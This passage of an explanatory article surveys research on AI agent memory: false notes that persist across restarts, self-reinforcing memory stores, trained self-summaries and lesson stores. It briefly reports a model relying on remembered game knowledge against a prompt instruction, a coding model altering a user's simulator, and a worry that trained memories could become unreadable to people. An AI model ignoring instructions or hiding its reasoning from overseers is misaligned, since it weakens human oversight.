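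qingze then added a rule to the prompt: notes are past guesses, and a note about being stuck is a hypothesis to test again. With this rule, Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This says little about whether the rule works, because Fable 5 is also a far stronger model.

Fable 5 also relied on what it remembered about Pokémon, although its prompt included an instruction not to. It planned an errand 141 turns before it received the parcel to deliver. This did no harm because it was remembering the right game. FireRed is also one of the games in which the guard wants tea. A reader couldn't tell from the wording of the note "find the Tea" that it would be correct in FireRed but false in Pokémon Blue.

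### Errors that multiply in a store

The Pokémon runs had no control group. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a very simple version of the loop hundreds of times. They invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, so that no model could know the answer from training. The false version differed by one digit. Each run began with a store of ten records, nine of them false in the main experiment. At each of 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, the model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. The software never removed any records.

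Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with the store mostly false, 39 with it mostly true, and eight in between. The first few answers usually decided the outcome. In each of two runs with the same Gemma model, seven of the first eight records the model saw were false. In one run it gave the true figure anyway, and then gave it in 148 of the 150 steps, which reduced the share of false records to 7%. In the other it repeated the false figure and never gave the true one, and the store ended 99% false.

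Even when only one record in ten was false at the start, half of one model's 20 runs ended with mostly false records. Larger models did no better overall, and all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended that way.

The researchers also tested the effect of correct information by replacing some of the model's answers with true records and varying when they arrived. The table shows the share of runs that ended mostly false, with each figure based on 15 runs. Without any added records, the share was 47%.

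| True records added | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Early corrections helped most. Adding fifteen true records at the start reduces the false share from 90% (9 of 10) to 36% (9 of 25). If the model has already written 135 false answers, adding the same fifteen records leaves the store 90% false. A larger experiment, with 220 runs for each schedule, confirmed the ranking of the schedules. The percentages are less reliable, because one rose from 47% to 79% in the larger experiment.

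Part of this result is arithmetic, because a correction in this store could dilute an error but never replace it. In that respect, the store is more like the pile of summaries than Gemini's list of goals. Gemini could change its goals at any time, so one good observation might have been enough to remove the false goal about the tea.

Models were less likely to repeat a false record when they knew the fact well. In a test with 36 real facts about capitals, models that saw only false records repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Training therefore helped these models resist false records, although it was the source of the false belief in the Pokémon game.

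The results also depended heavily on how the software selected records. Many real systems choose the records most similar to the question instead of picking at random. When Chen and colleagues did this, only 3% of runs that began with one false record in ten ended with mostly false records, compared with 53% under random selection. But every run that began with nine false records in ten ended with mostly false records. The experiment with random selection may therefore exaggerate the danger to a store that starts out mostly correct.

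### Memories that were true somewhere else

The detail about the tea was true of another game. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem with stored examples in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. They call a memory false when an agent applying its lesson earns a much lower reward on a new task than on the tasks the memory came from. This can happen because the memory contains a misleading coincidence, the environment has changed, or the memory conflicts with what the model learned in training.

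In one test, a small Llama model received six film reviews, with the tag "[!]" on every positive one. It then received a negative review with the same tag. A model misled by its memory would call that review positive.

Their method, FAME, tries to detect false memory before the model answers. It compares the model's internal activations on the new question with those on the remembered examples, and checks whether the change crosses a boundary between sound and false memory. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a case of false memory above a sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FAME scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on four tests, while the model's confidence in its answer scored between 0.50 and 0.68.

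Tran and colleagues show that a confident answer is poor evidence that the memory behind it is sound. Their broader conclusion, that answers alone can't identify false memory, is too broad, because they needed the correct answers to score their own method. They also found that giving the model more examples from a misleading memory made the errors more common, so an agent shouldn't treat several similar notes as independent confirmation.

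FAME needs specially written test questions and access to the model's activations. A developer who uses Claude or GPT through an ordinary interface can't run it, so they have to check the notes themselves.

### Checking notes on restart

The most useful check is to observe the world again before relying on a note. Anthropic's coding routine does this by starting the application and testing its basic functions. In Pokémon Blue, the agent could have tested its note by offering the guard an ordinary drink.

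But a model can misread new evidence to fit its assumptions, even when it receives a new screenshot on every turn, as the small model in qingze's run did. Opus 4.5 spent weeks searching an office building for a key card that was lying on the floor. It assumed that items on the ground were worthless, and on the rare occasions when it noticed the card, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It might help if the agent described the scene before the harness showed it the notes, and then chose an action whose result would differ if a note were wrong. None of these experiments tested that order.

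Dates help an agent see which events happened after a note was written. In the invoice task, a step number on the line "date filter finished" would have shown the new agent that the line was written before the two test failures in the log. The harness should add the number so that the model can't get it wrong. But an old note may still be correct, and models are poor at telling which notes have expired. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark called STALE, on which the best models noticed an invalid memory only about 55% of the time.

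A note should also record where its claim came from. "Tea needed: remembered from training, not seen in this game" would have been much easier to doubt than "find the Tea". But in the store experiments, marking the source of each record made a difference only when the marks were related to which records were true. A harness could link each note to the screenshot or tool result that supports it, and mark the note as a guess if there isn't one.

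Liao and colleagues proposed another way to preserve doubt, a design called Belief Memory that stores several possible conclusions, each with a probability that changes as new observations arrive. Chen and colleagues haven't tested whether it would work in their loop, where false answers could raise the probability of the wrong conclusion.

A simple agreement check can make the problem worse. In one test, a filter accepted only answers that agreed with the majority of the records. When most records were already false, the filter rejected corrections, and all five models ended with stores that were about 99% false.

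An agent doesn't have time to check every note at every restart, so it should start with the ones its current plan depends on, especially after several failed attempts. After searching three buildings and finding no tea, the agent should go back to the guard and check whether he wants tea at all.

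## Models trained to continue from a short text they write themselves

In most of the systems described so far, a prompt specifies what the model should put in its summary or notes, and whoever wrote the prompt had to guess what later steps would need. Developers can instead train a model by having it work through a task in a chain of short contexts, each starting from text the model wrote in the previous one, and rewarding it if the final result is good.

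The basic scheme fits in one line:

m(t+1) = f(m(t), x(t))

Here m(t) is the current memory, x(t) is the new input (such as a page of a document or the result of a tool call), and f is the model. The model reads both and writes a new memory, and the harness discards everything else. The context therefore stays the same size however long the task runs. With a memory of 1,000 tokens, the invoice agent would process about 5,000 tokens at every step, instead of a history that grows to 200,000 tokens.

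### What a short memory has to contain

A memory is good enough if the agent can decide as well from it as from the full history. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, take two conditions for this from the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Write h(t) for the full history, a for a possible action and r for the reward. Then for every action:

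- E[r | h(t), a] = E[r | m(t), a], so the history gives no better forecast of the reward than the memory does.
- P(x(t) | h(t), a) = P(x(t) | m(t), a), so it gives no better forecast of what the agent will see next.

If both conditions hold at every step, the discarded text could not improve the agent's estimate of how a plan will turn out. The second condition is necessary because two situations can give the same immediate reward but lead to different situations later.

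Both conditions are hard to meet because the model builds each memory only from the previous one and the new input, so a fact has to survive every update from when the agent learns it until it is needed. The conditions also depend on what the reward measures. If the reward doesn't penalize changes to the invoice database, a memory that omits the ban on schema changes can still fully satisfy both.

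### Reasoning in chunks

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens for one maths problem. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a model to do this in pieces. "Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Their method, Delethink, works like this:

1. The model receives the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens.
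2. If it hasn't finished, software deletes all but the last 4,000 tokens. It also keeps the first hundred, which may contain a plan.
3. The model receives the problem and the kept text in a fresh context, and writes up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. This repeats until the model answers or reaches five chunks, which allows 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

The software always carries over the end of each chunk without asking the model for a summary, so the model has to learn to write whatever it will need there before the chunk ends. In training, the model made eight attempts at each problem and earned a point for each correct answer within the limit. Training then made the model more likely to produce all the chunks of the better attempts, including the text that carried over.

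A small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained with Delethink matched or beat a copy trained on unbroken reasoning of 24,000 tokens in three maths competitions, and did at least as well on science questions and programming. A version trained on only 8,000 unbroken tokens scored 5.5 points lower, so Delethink's later chunks improved its results. The Delethink model also kept improving when the researchers let it reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the conventional versions levelled off around their training limits.

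Before any Delethink training, the model could already reason about as well in 8,000-token chunks as without them. When the researchers ran the conventionally trained model in chunks, its score rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as all its reinforcement learning had added. They suspect that a short context makes the model act as if it still has plenty of room, which would be the opposite of Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early.

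Maths also suits the method, because a page of working often produces one result that the model can restate. Crosswords are harder, because the solver needs every word already filled in. Two larger models without Delethink training did about as well with chunks as without them on 7×7 puzzles. On 14×14 puzzles, where the filled grid may not fit in the carry-over, they did worse with chunks.

The best carry-over length also varied by model. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, cutting the carry-over from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to models of the family that the researchers had trained, but a Qwen model did better with a longer one. When the researchers cut the chunks to 2,000 tokens, models almost never finished within the limit.

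### What the chunks save

A model's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier token in the context. A single context of 96,000 tokens requires about 96,000² / 2, or 4.6 billion, comparisons. Splitting those tokens into twelve separate chunks of 8,000 reduces this to 12 × 8,000² / 2, or 384 million, a twelfth as many. With chunks, the number of comparisons grows with total length times chunk length instead of total length squared.

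Delethink gets only about half of that saving because its chunks overlap. Each chunk after the first adds 4,000 new tokens, so 96,000 tokens take 23 chunks and 736 million comparisons, roughly a sixth of the original number. The model also processes the carried-over text a second time, which nearly doubles the work in the rest of the network. Below about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more computation than ordinary reasoning.

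Aghajohari and colleagues estimate from timed training steps that training at an average length of 96,000 tokens would take one H100 graphics processor 7 months with Delethink and 27 months without it. They could not afford the conventional run, so they could not compare accuracy at that length. After 150 further training steps with a 96,000-token limit, their Delethink model solved 49% of the problems in a 2024 maths competition.

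### Reading with a memory that the model overwrites

Delethink's software selects which text to keep by its position, but in *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) the model makes the selection. It reads a long document 5,000 tokens at a time and, after each piece, rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answers a question from the memory alone. The model is given the question at the start, so it can judge whether each piece seems to help answer it.

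The researchers trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They hid the relevant articles among about 200 others and removed questions that the models could answer without reading anything. As in Delethink, only the final answer earned a reward, and training applied the result to every memory update that led to that answer.

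The training documents had at most 60,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on much longer documents and compares it with two alternatives that used Qwen models of the same size. For the last column, software searched the document and gave an untrained model the eight articles that best matched the question.

| Document length | MemAgent | Million-token window | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 80% | 60% | 78% |
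| 112,000 tokens | 81% | 50% | 77% |
| 896,000 tokens | 76% | 0% | 74% |
| 3.5 million tokens | 71% | not tested | 65% |

A document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 updates. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a needed fact, a fact from the first page would survive only about half the time, so the trained model must lose facts much less often than that. Unlike Delethink, this procedure needed training to work well. Without training, it did much worse as documents grew, and on a set of shorter but denser texts it barely raised scores or even lowered them.

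However, the scores in the search column stay within five points of MemAgent's up to 896,000 tokens. The search method uses no special training and keeps the whole document available.

### How a false fact enters the memory

Yu and colleagues also describe some failures. In one, the model was asked for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. It didn't know which company that was, so it collected the headquarters of various companies. By the 60th piece, its memory included those of a Canadian pizza chain and a maker of car parts.

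At piece 289, the model read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. It tried to add this to the end of its memory, but the memory was full and the limit cut the entry off before the word "Mumbai". The memory also contained a line that placed "the company's corporate headquarters" in Faridabad, without naming the company. By piece 317, the model had linked Faridabad to Tata. When it read at piece 433 that Warrier had worked for Tata, it combined this with the mistaken link and answered Faridabad.

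This error resembles the one in the search for tea in Pokémon Blue, where a note had also lost its origin, but this one did not require a guess. A true statement about another company became false when the company's name disappeared from it, and the model treated the false version as established in every later update.

In another failure, the model had to identify the younger brother of an actor who appeared in a cartoon episode. It read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother before it read that Doyle-Murray was in the episode, and by then its memory no longer contained the fact about the brothers. When the model first read that fact, nothing distinguished this pair from any other brothers in the document, so better judgement would hardly have helped. To be safe, it would have had to keep all of them in memory, and 1,024 tokens may not be enough for that.

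### KEEPER's four training signals

A correct final answer is a weak signal for teaching a model to keep a good memory, because it doesn't show which sentence in the memory helped. Choi and colleagues tested four signals that are more direct. Their agent, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, performs simple experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld, both text-based worlds. After every action, it rewrites a memory of at most 150 tokens.

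The agent first learned by imitating recorded examples, each with a reference memory. The researchers then added signals to this stage, which act on the model's internal activations at the end of the memory:

- **Reward preservation** trains the activations to predict a score: 1 if the action finished a subtask, −1 if it was invalid and 0 otherwise.
- **Predictive preservation** trains them to predict the meaning of the next observation and memory.
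- **Semantic anchoring** pulls them towards the meaning of the reference memory.
- **Update stability** alters the incoming memory, for example by deleting a sentence, swapping one object for another or inserting a made-up event. It then penalises the model if its activations change by more than the memory did.

The first two correspond to the two conditions for a sufficient memory. These are the results on tasks that the agent had not seen in training, before and after a further round of reinforcement learning that was the same for all versions:

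| Added signal | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2, then 42.1 | 92.5%, then 92.5% |
| Reward preservation | 49.0, then 50.5 | 95.5%, then 94.8% |
| Predictive preservation | 44.5, then 46.3 | 91.8%, then 92.5% |
| Semantic anchoring | 40.9, then 44.6 | 90.3%, then 91.0% |
| Update stability | 48.6, then 49.0 | 94.8%, then 94.0% |
| All four | 47.7, then 49.7 | 91.8%, then 93.3% |

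Reward preservation scored highest in every test, including a smaller one with a Qwen model. The margins on ALFWorld are small. The rise from 92.5% to 95.5% is four more successes on 134 unseen tasks, and the researchers used a single random seed. The gain of more than eight points on ScienceWorld after reinforcement learning is more convincing.

Predicting what comes next helped less than the theory suggests it should. This may be because the theory concerns what the memory contains, while these signals train activations that the model computes after receiving the reference memory. The model could satisfy them by learning to read that text well, without learning to write a better one. The same parameters also choose the agent's actions, so a higher score may reflect better choices from an equally poor memory.

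### Errors inherited from the last memory

Choi and colleagues also asked whether such agents pass on their own mistakes. They use the term "self-consistency bias" for a false claim that was already in the incoming memory and survives the update. To detect it, they compare each claim with what the agent observed. Comparing successive memories with each other would miss these errors, since a faithfully copied error appears in both.

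In one ScienceWorld run, the incoming memory placed the agent in the bathroom and an unknown substance in a metal pot. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the substance. That false claim persisted over the following updates, even though the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. It then became vague and finally disappeared without a correction. The location also became wrong again.

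So an agent can overlook plain evidence, and a correction may not last. The example can't show how common this is, because the researchers picked the run afterwards. The run also used the version without any added signal. The researchers didn't measure whether any of the four signals removes false claims or preserves true ones, so KEEPER's higher scores don't show that its memories are more accurate.

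A test would need to count both the errors and the facts that remain in memory, because an agent that forgot everything would inherit no errors. Update stability risks losing facts along with errors, because it discourages the model from reacting strongly to changes in its memory, whether a change introduces a falsehood or removes a fact. Researchers could plant ten false claims and ten true ones in a memory, then count how many of each remain after twenty updates, with and without observations that contradict the false ones.

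### Self-summaries in a deployed coding model

Cursor used this kind of training for Composer, the model in its coding tool. When Composer's context reaches a set length, the tool's harness inserts a request to summarise it. Composer reasons about what to keep, writes the summary and continues from it, along with its plan and list of remaining tasks. The tool became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

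During training, the model also writes summaries and continues from them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the final reward applies to every token in that chain, including the summaries. Summaries that omit critical information tend to lead to failed tasks, so training makes them less likely.

In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compare this method with a carefully tuned prompt that is thousands of tokens long and has nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. Summaries from that prompt averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needs little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own benchmark, with compaction at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, compaction caused half as much error with Composer's summaries as with the longer ones. The comparison may favour Composer's method somewhat,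 since the model had been trained to continue from its own short summaries but not from the long ones.

Cassano and Rush reproduce one summary from a task in which Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The summary reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. In it, Composer wrote that the expected image file "never appeared in tests", identified where the program stopped and listed possible causes to check. It also warned that it had changed the simulator supplied by the user, and that one of those changes could hide bugs. This is a far better summary than "date filter finished", and Composer went on to solve the task, but it is a single example that the company chose to publish.

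OpenAI reports that GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, which it trained to work through compaction, ran for more than 24 hours on some internal tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how the training worked.

### Training and the log

The best argument for training is that it replaces guesses about what matters with evidence. Composer's summaries were a fifth as long as the prompted ones and worked better, and MemAgent's procedure was unreliable until the model was trained to use it. The Tübingen experiments found that prompted summaries can lower an agent's score and lose most of its rules.

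Training teaches a model to keep only the information that affects its reward. Cursor rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, with further rewards for things like style and communication. If few training tasks include a rule such as "don't change the schema", or if breaking the rule doesn't lower the reward, training will do little to make Composer keep such rules in its 1,000-token summary. Cassano and Rush measured coding performance but not whether the summaries kept users' constraints. A harness whose model is trained this way should still store those constraints outside the summary.

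The reward is also imprecise. If four of eight attempts at a task succeed, training reinforces every token in those four equally, including a false line in a summary that happened to do no harm. Over many attempts, harmful lines should become less common, but a habit that is harmless in training may do harm elsewhere.

A more speculative worry is that people may not be able to read these memories. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model short of space might learn to pack broader ideas into single tokens. Composer's summaries are in plain English, but a reward for finished work doesn't require them to be.

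Text discarded from a trained model's memory need not be lost. The model can work from its short memory while the harness keeps a full log, as in Managed Agents, and 3.5 million tokens of text take up only about 14 megabytes. In the example of the two brothers, one search of the log for "Brian Doyle-Murray" would have recovered the missing fact. A file of old memories would also have been enough, because the model had briefly noted the relationship before a later update removed it. Choi and colleagues mention ReMemR1, a method that retrieves earlier memories this way. A model may also need training to use such a store, as the small Qwen model with a search tool did in research sessions.

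The Faridabad error is harder to fix with a log. The model searching for Bill Murray had detected that it lacked a name, but the model that answered "Faridabad" treated the headquarters as already found, so it had no reason to look anything up. Linking each line to its source, as with the Pokémon notes, could have exposed the mistake, because the line about Faridabad came from an article about a different company.

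## Lessons that carry old errors forward: the Anti-Persistence experiments

The false notes in the Pokémon games misled an agent within one task. Many agents also carry lessons from one task to the next. After each task, a model writes down what it seems to have learned, and software retrieves the lesson when a similar task comes up. A wrong lesson can spoil work that has little to do with the task it came from.

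Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ask whether an agent should keep such lessons at all. Their design, Anti-Persistence, keeps only the agent's trajectories, which are records of what it did and observed on each task, and whether it succeeded. For each task, it has a model write new guidance from these records, then deletes that guidance when the task ends.

### How a wrong lesson returns

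Suppose the two failing tests in the invoice task had nothing to do with time zones, and the filter was simply leaving out the last day of the range. The agent converts all the dates to UTC, later corrects the comparison as well, and the tests pass. The error could then spread like this:

1. The model writes the lesson "when date tests fail in this application, convert the dates to UTC", and the software stores it.
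2. A month later, date tests fail in a new sales report. The software retrieves the lesson and the agent converts the dates. This doesn't help, so the agent keeps looking until it finds and fixes the real mistake.
3. The harness stores the trajectory as a success. It includes the useless conversion, which also moves some late-evening sales to the wrong day, though no test covers that.
4. A model looks through recent successes for lessons, without seeing the old one. It finds a conversion followed by passing tests and writes "convert dates to UTC before comparing them".

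Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The model has inferred a new lesson that contains the old error, rather than just reusing a bad lesson. A label such as "success" applies to a whole trajectory, so it doesn't show which actions helped.

Wrong lessons do arise in practice. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe one from ALFWorld, the text-based world of household chores. The lesson was that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object sat beside the lit lamp. The trajectory behind the lesson contradicted this, but the agent followed the lesson and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

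### Why deleting the lesson is not enough

If a developer deletes the lesson from step 1, the lesson from step 4 stays because it is a separate entry. Any lesson derived from the first stays unless the developer deletes it too. Deleting lessons also doesn't change the trajectories, so the one from step 3 remains, and a model could infer the same thing from it again.

The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to forget something. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day, and a week later it uses the summary to write a profile of her. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in both the summary and the profile. In a test in *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), a single question recovered a deleted code from a small Qwen model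 about two thirds of the time. Matched agents that had never received the code never produced it. The summaries in that test copied the records word for word, so the code was certain to survive in them, whereas real summaries might omit it.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted source entries, corrected them or made them outdated in six ordinary memory products. Between 70% and 94% of the entries derived from those sources remained available to the agent. Withdrawing every derived entry reduces this to zero, but the software needs a complete record of which entry came from which.

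The safe way to keep that record is to count everything the model saw while writing an entry as one of its sources. However, this also deletes many entries that didn't draw on the deleted messages. If an entry has f source messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the entry's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)^f. With p at 1%, an entry written from four messages survives 96% of the time, but one written from 130 messages survives only 27% of the time. Ameur and colleagues measured losses close to these predictions. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the memories written from four messages at a time and 73% of those written from whole sessions. The model can rewrite the lost entries from the remaining messages, but this takes extra computation.

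### Guidance for one task only

Anti-Persistence needs no family tree of lessons because it never stores one. It keeps the trajectories and a log of how it used them on each task, and chooses between four modes:

- "None" gives the agent up to five similar trajectories as they are.
- "Imitation" has a model extract useful patterns of action from up to five successes.
- "Strategic" has the model turn successes into a plan, with subgoals and their order.
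- "Corrective" has it write warnings based on up to five failures, with one success for contrast.

To choose a mode, the software looks up the ten most similar tasks in the log and computes a score for each mode:

score = r + c × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the mode's average reward on those tasks, N is the number of tasks looked up and n is how many of them used the mode. The second term favours modes that the software has seldom tried on such tasks, and c sets how strongly. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The average gives more weight to more similar or more recent tasks.

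Wang and colleagues work through an invented example in which the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. They set c to 0.5 and, for this example, set a penalty of 0.20 for writing guidance. The corrective mode appears in two of the ten logged tasks, with an average reward of 0.65, so its score is 0.65 + 0.5 × √(2.30 / 2) = 1.19. The imitation mode appears in four tasks, with an average reward of 0.10, and scores 0.48. The other two modes score 0.84 and 0.64, so the software chooses the corrective mode. A model reads three failed trajectories and writes three warnings, such as not to heat an object before picking it up. The agent then succeeds in six actions. The harness stores those actions, the result and the choice of mode, and deletes the warnings.

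The software rotates through the modes during the first three rounds, and later picks one at random a tenth of the time. Otherwise it might never retry a mode that failed early by bad luck.

### Results after ten rounds

The researchers tested the design in ALFWorld, in the science experiments of ScienceWorld, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a description. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks: 134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld. They did this three times with each of three models. These are the average success rates after the tenth round:

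| Model and benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
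| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Trajectories alone beat lessons alone in seven of the nine settings, and adding lessons to the trajectories usually hurt performance. Anti-Persistence did best of all the methods tested in seven settings. With Gemma, keeping both trajectories and lessons did better on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion, an older method that stores the model's written reflections, did better on ALFWorld (98.0%). Both margins are small compared with the variation between runs.

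ExpeL, which maintains a list of rules, scored only 7.2% on ALFWorld with Llama, far below Llama's score with no memory. It scored 88.0% with Qwen and 96.7% with Gemma on the same tasks, so the low score reflects Llama as much as stored rules. Llama also did badly on ScienceWorld when it had both trajectories and lessons. It stopped almost at once, making barely more than one model call per task, compared with about five when it had only trajectories. Bad advice might have caused this, but so might a confusing prompt.

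A more direct test used the same method throughout and changed only whether the software deleted the guidance or stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered Llama's score from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen lost 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. This is the paper's best evidence for deleting guidance, and it again suggests that storing guidance hurts weaker models more.

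The method's advantage over plain trajectories is less secure. Wang and colleagues tried eight alternative values for three of its settings, such as how many trajectories to retrieve, using Qwen on two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, the method still beat plain trajectories every time. On WebShop, it beat them only at the default settings. With the alternative values it scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, compared with 50.7% for plain trajectories. The method also makes only slightly fewer model calls, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for plain trajectories.

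### Evidence that errors reproduce

None of these scores shows that old errors reappeared in new lessons. To check, the researchers flagged a lesson as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that didn't. They then traced each lesson's parents, the stored lessons in the agent's context when it produced the trajectories behind the new lesson. In most of the six settings, lessons with a suspect parent were more often suspect than lessons without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

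Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. If the software retrieves a good lesson mainly for difficult tasks, agents using it will fail more often and the lesson will look suspect. A new lesson drawn from those tasks will probably come up on difficult tasks too. The audit also omits the number of lessons in each group, and nobody checked whether a suspect lesson and its parent contained the same mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

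An experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, comes closer to showing a cause. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from a stream of visual puzzles, adding new ones without changing the old. An agent using these lessons solved 50% of test puzzles when GPT-5.4 could see its earlier lessons while writing, and 70% when the researchers hid them. So old lessons can make new ones worse. But GPT-5.4 read the old lessons directly, whereas error reproduction as Wang and colleagues define it can happen through trajectories alone.

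Two smaller studies in the appendices to Wang and colleagues' paper complicate the case against lessons. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect versions of reusable instructions for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. Qwen succeeded on 23% of tasks with no instructions, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The correct instructions therefore gained about five tasks and the incorrect ones lost about one, so an agent that deletes everything it infers would also lose the benefit of correct lessons.

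In the other study, GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson before the software stored it. Screening raised the score of the lessons-only agent on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent store lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. A strong model had checked these lessons, so removing obvious mistakes may not be enough. Both studies report only overall rates, not how much they varied between runs.

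### Belief Memory keeps several explanations

Belief Memory, the design mentioned earlier, keeps inferences but gives each possible conclusion a probability instead of settling on one. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service, API X, keep timing out. An ordinary memory stores "API X failed". The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the request that would prove the note wrong. Belief Memory also stores the possibility that the service is temporarily limiting requests.

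When an observation supports an explanation, the software updates its probability p with this rule:

new p = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − e)

Here e is the strength of the evidence, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. The software caps the result at 0.99, so no explanation becomes certain. A new explanation starts between 0.7 and 0.9. If an observation supports a competing explanation, p drops to 0.25.

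Liao and colleagues put no numbers on their example, but suppose the model gives the first timeout two explanations and later judges the evidence at 0.5 for each timeout and 0.8 for a successful retry:

| Event | "API X is down" | "API X is limiting requests" |
|---|---|---|
| First timeout | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second timeout, which the model takes as a sign that the API is down | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| A retry succeeds, which it takes as a sign of a temporary limit | 0.25 | 0.85 |
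| Another timeout, which it takes as a sign that the API is down | 0.63 | 0.25 |

After the second timeout, the agent still sees that the service may only be limiting requests, so it has a reason to try again. In the last row, however, the drop to 0.25 lets a single timeout reverse the ranking. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memory because one new timeout can also flip it back to the wrong conclusion, but here the other explanation remains visible. The formula also treats every observation as independent, so ten timeouts from one brief outage would push "API X is down" to the cap.

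In ALFWorld, a Qwen model with Belief Memory built from 1,500 example trajectories succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, which used 3,000 trajectories, and 22.4% with no memory. With 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, Belief Memory scored slightly below that method. On LoCoMo, which tests question answering about long conversations, Belief Memory with GPT-4o-mini scored 42.4 for word overlap with the right answer, compared with a published score of 41.0 for Mem0, a widely used memory system.

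Success in ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when the researchers kept only the most likely explanation, but was 51.8% when they kept all the explanations and hid the probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the agent see the alternatives rather than their probabilities. In LoCoMo, the probabilities mattered more.

The ALFWorld test doesn't include the vicious circle that motivated the design, because the software built the memory once, from expert demonstrations, and the agent's own mistakes never entered it. A separate test put 102 false entries into the memory, followed by a mix of correct and misleading observations. Belief Memory corrected nearly twice as many of these entries as a memory that held one conclusion at a time.

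Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a similar system on three LoCoMo conversations and found that updating probabilities did no better than keeping the latest value. Ordinary conversations seldom contain contradictory evidence. Probabilities helped when observations included an indication of their reliability, scoring 100 against 67 on a test built for this. But a confidently worded falsehood received a reliability of 0.96, so Singh limits the reliability of any statement by the reliability of its source. *LAMB* (2026) objects that writing out several explanations repeats the evidence they share, which takes up space in a limited memory.

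### Keeping records or keeping inferences

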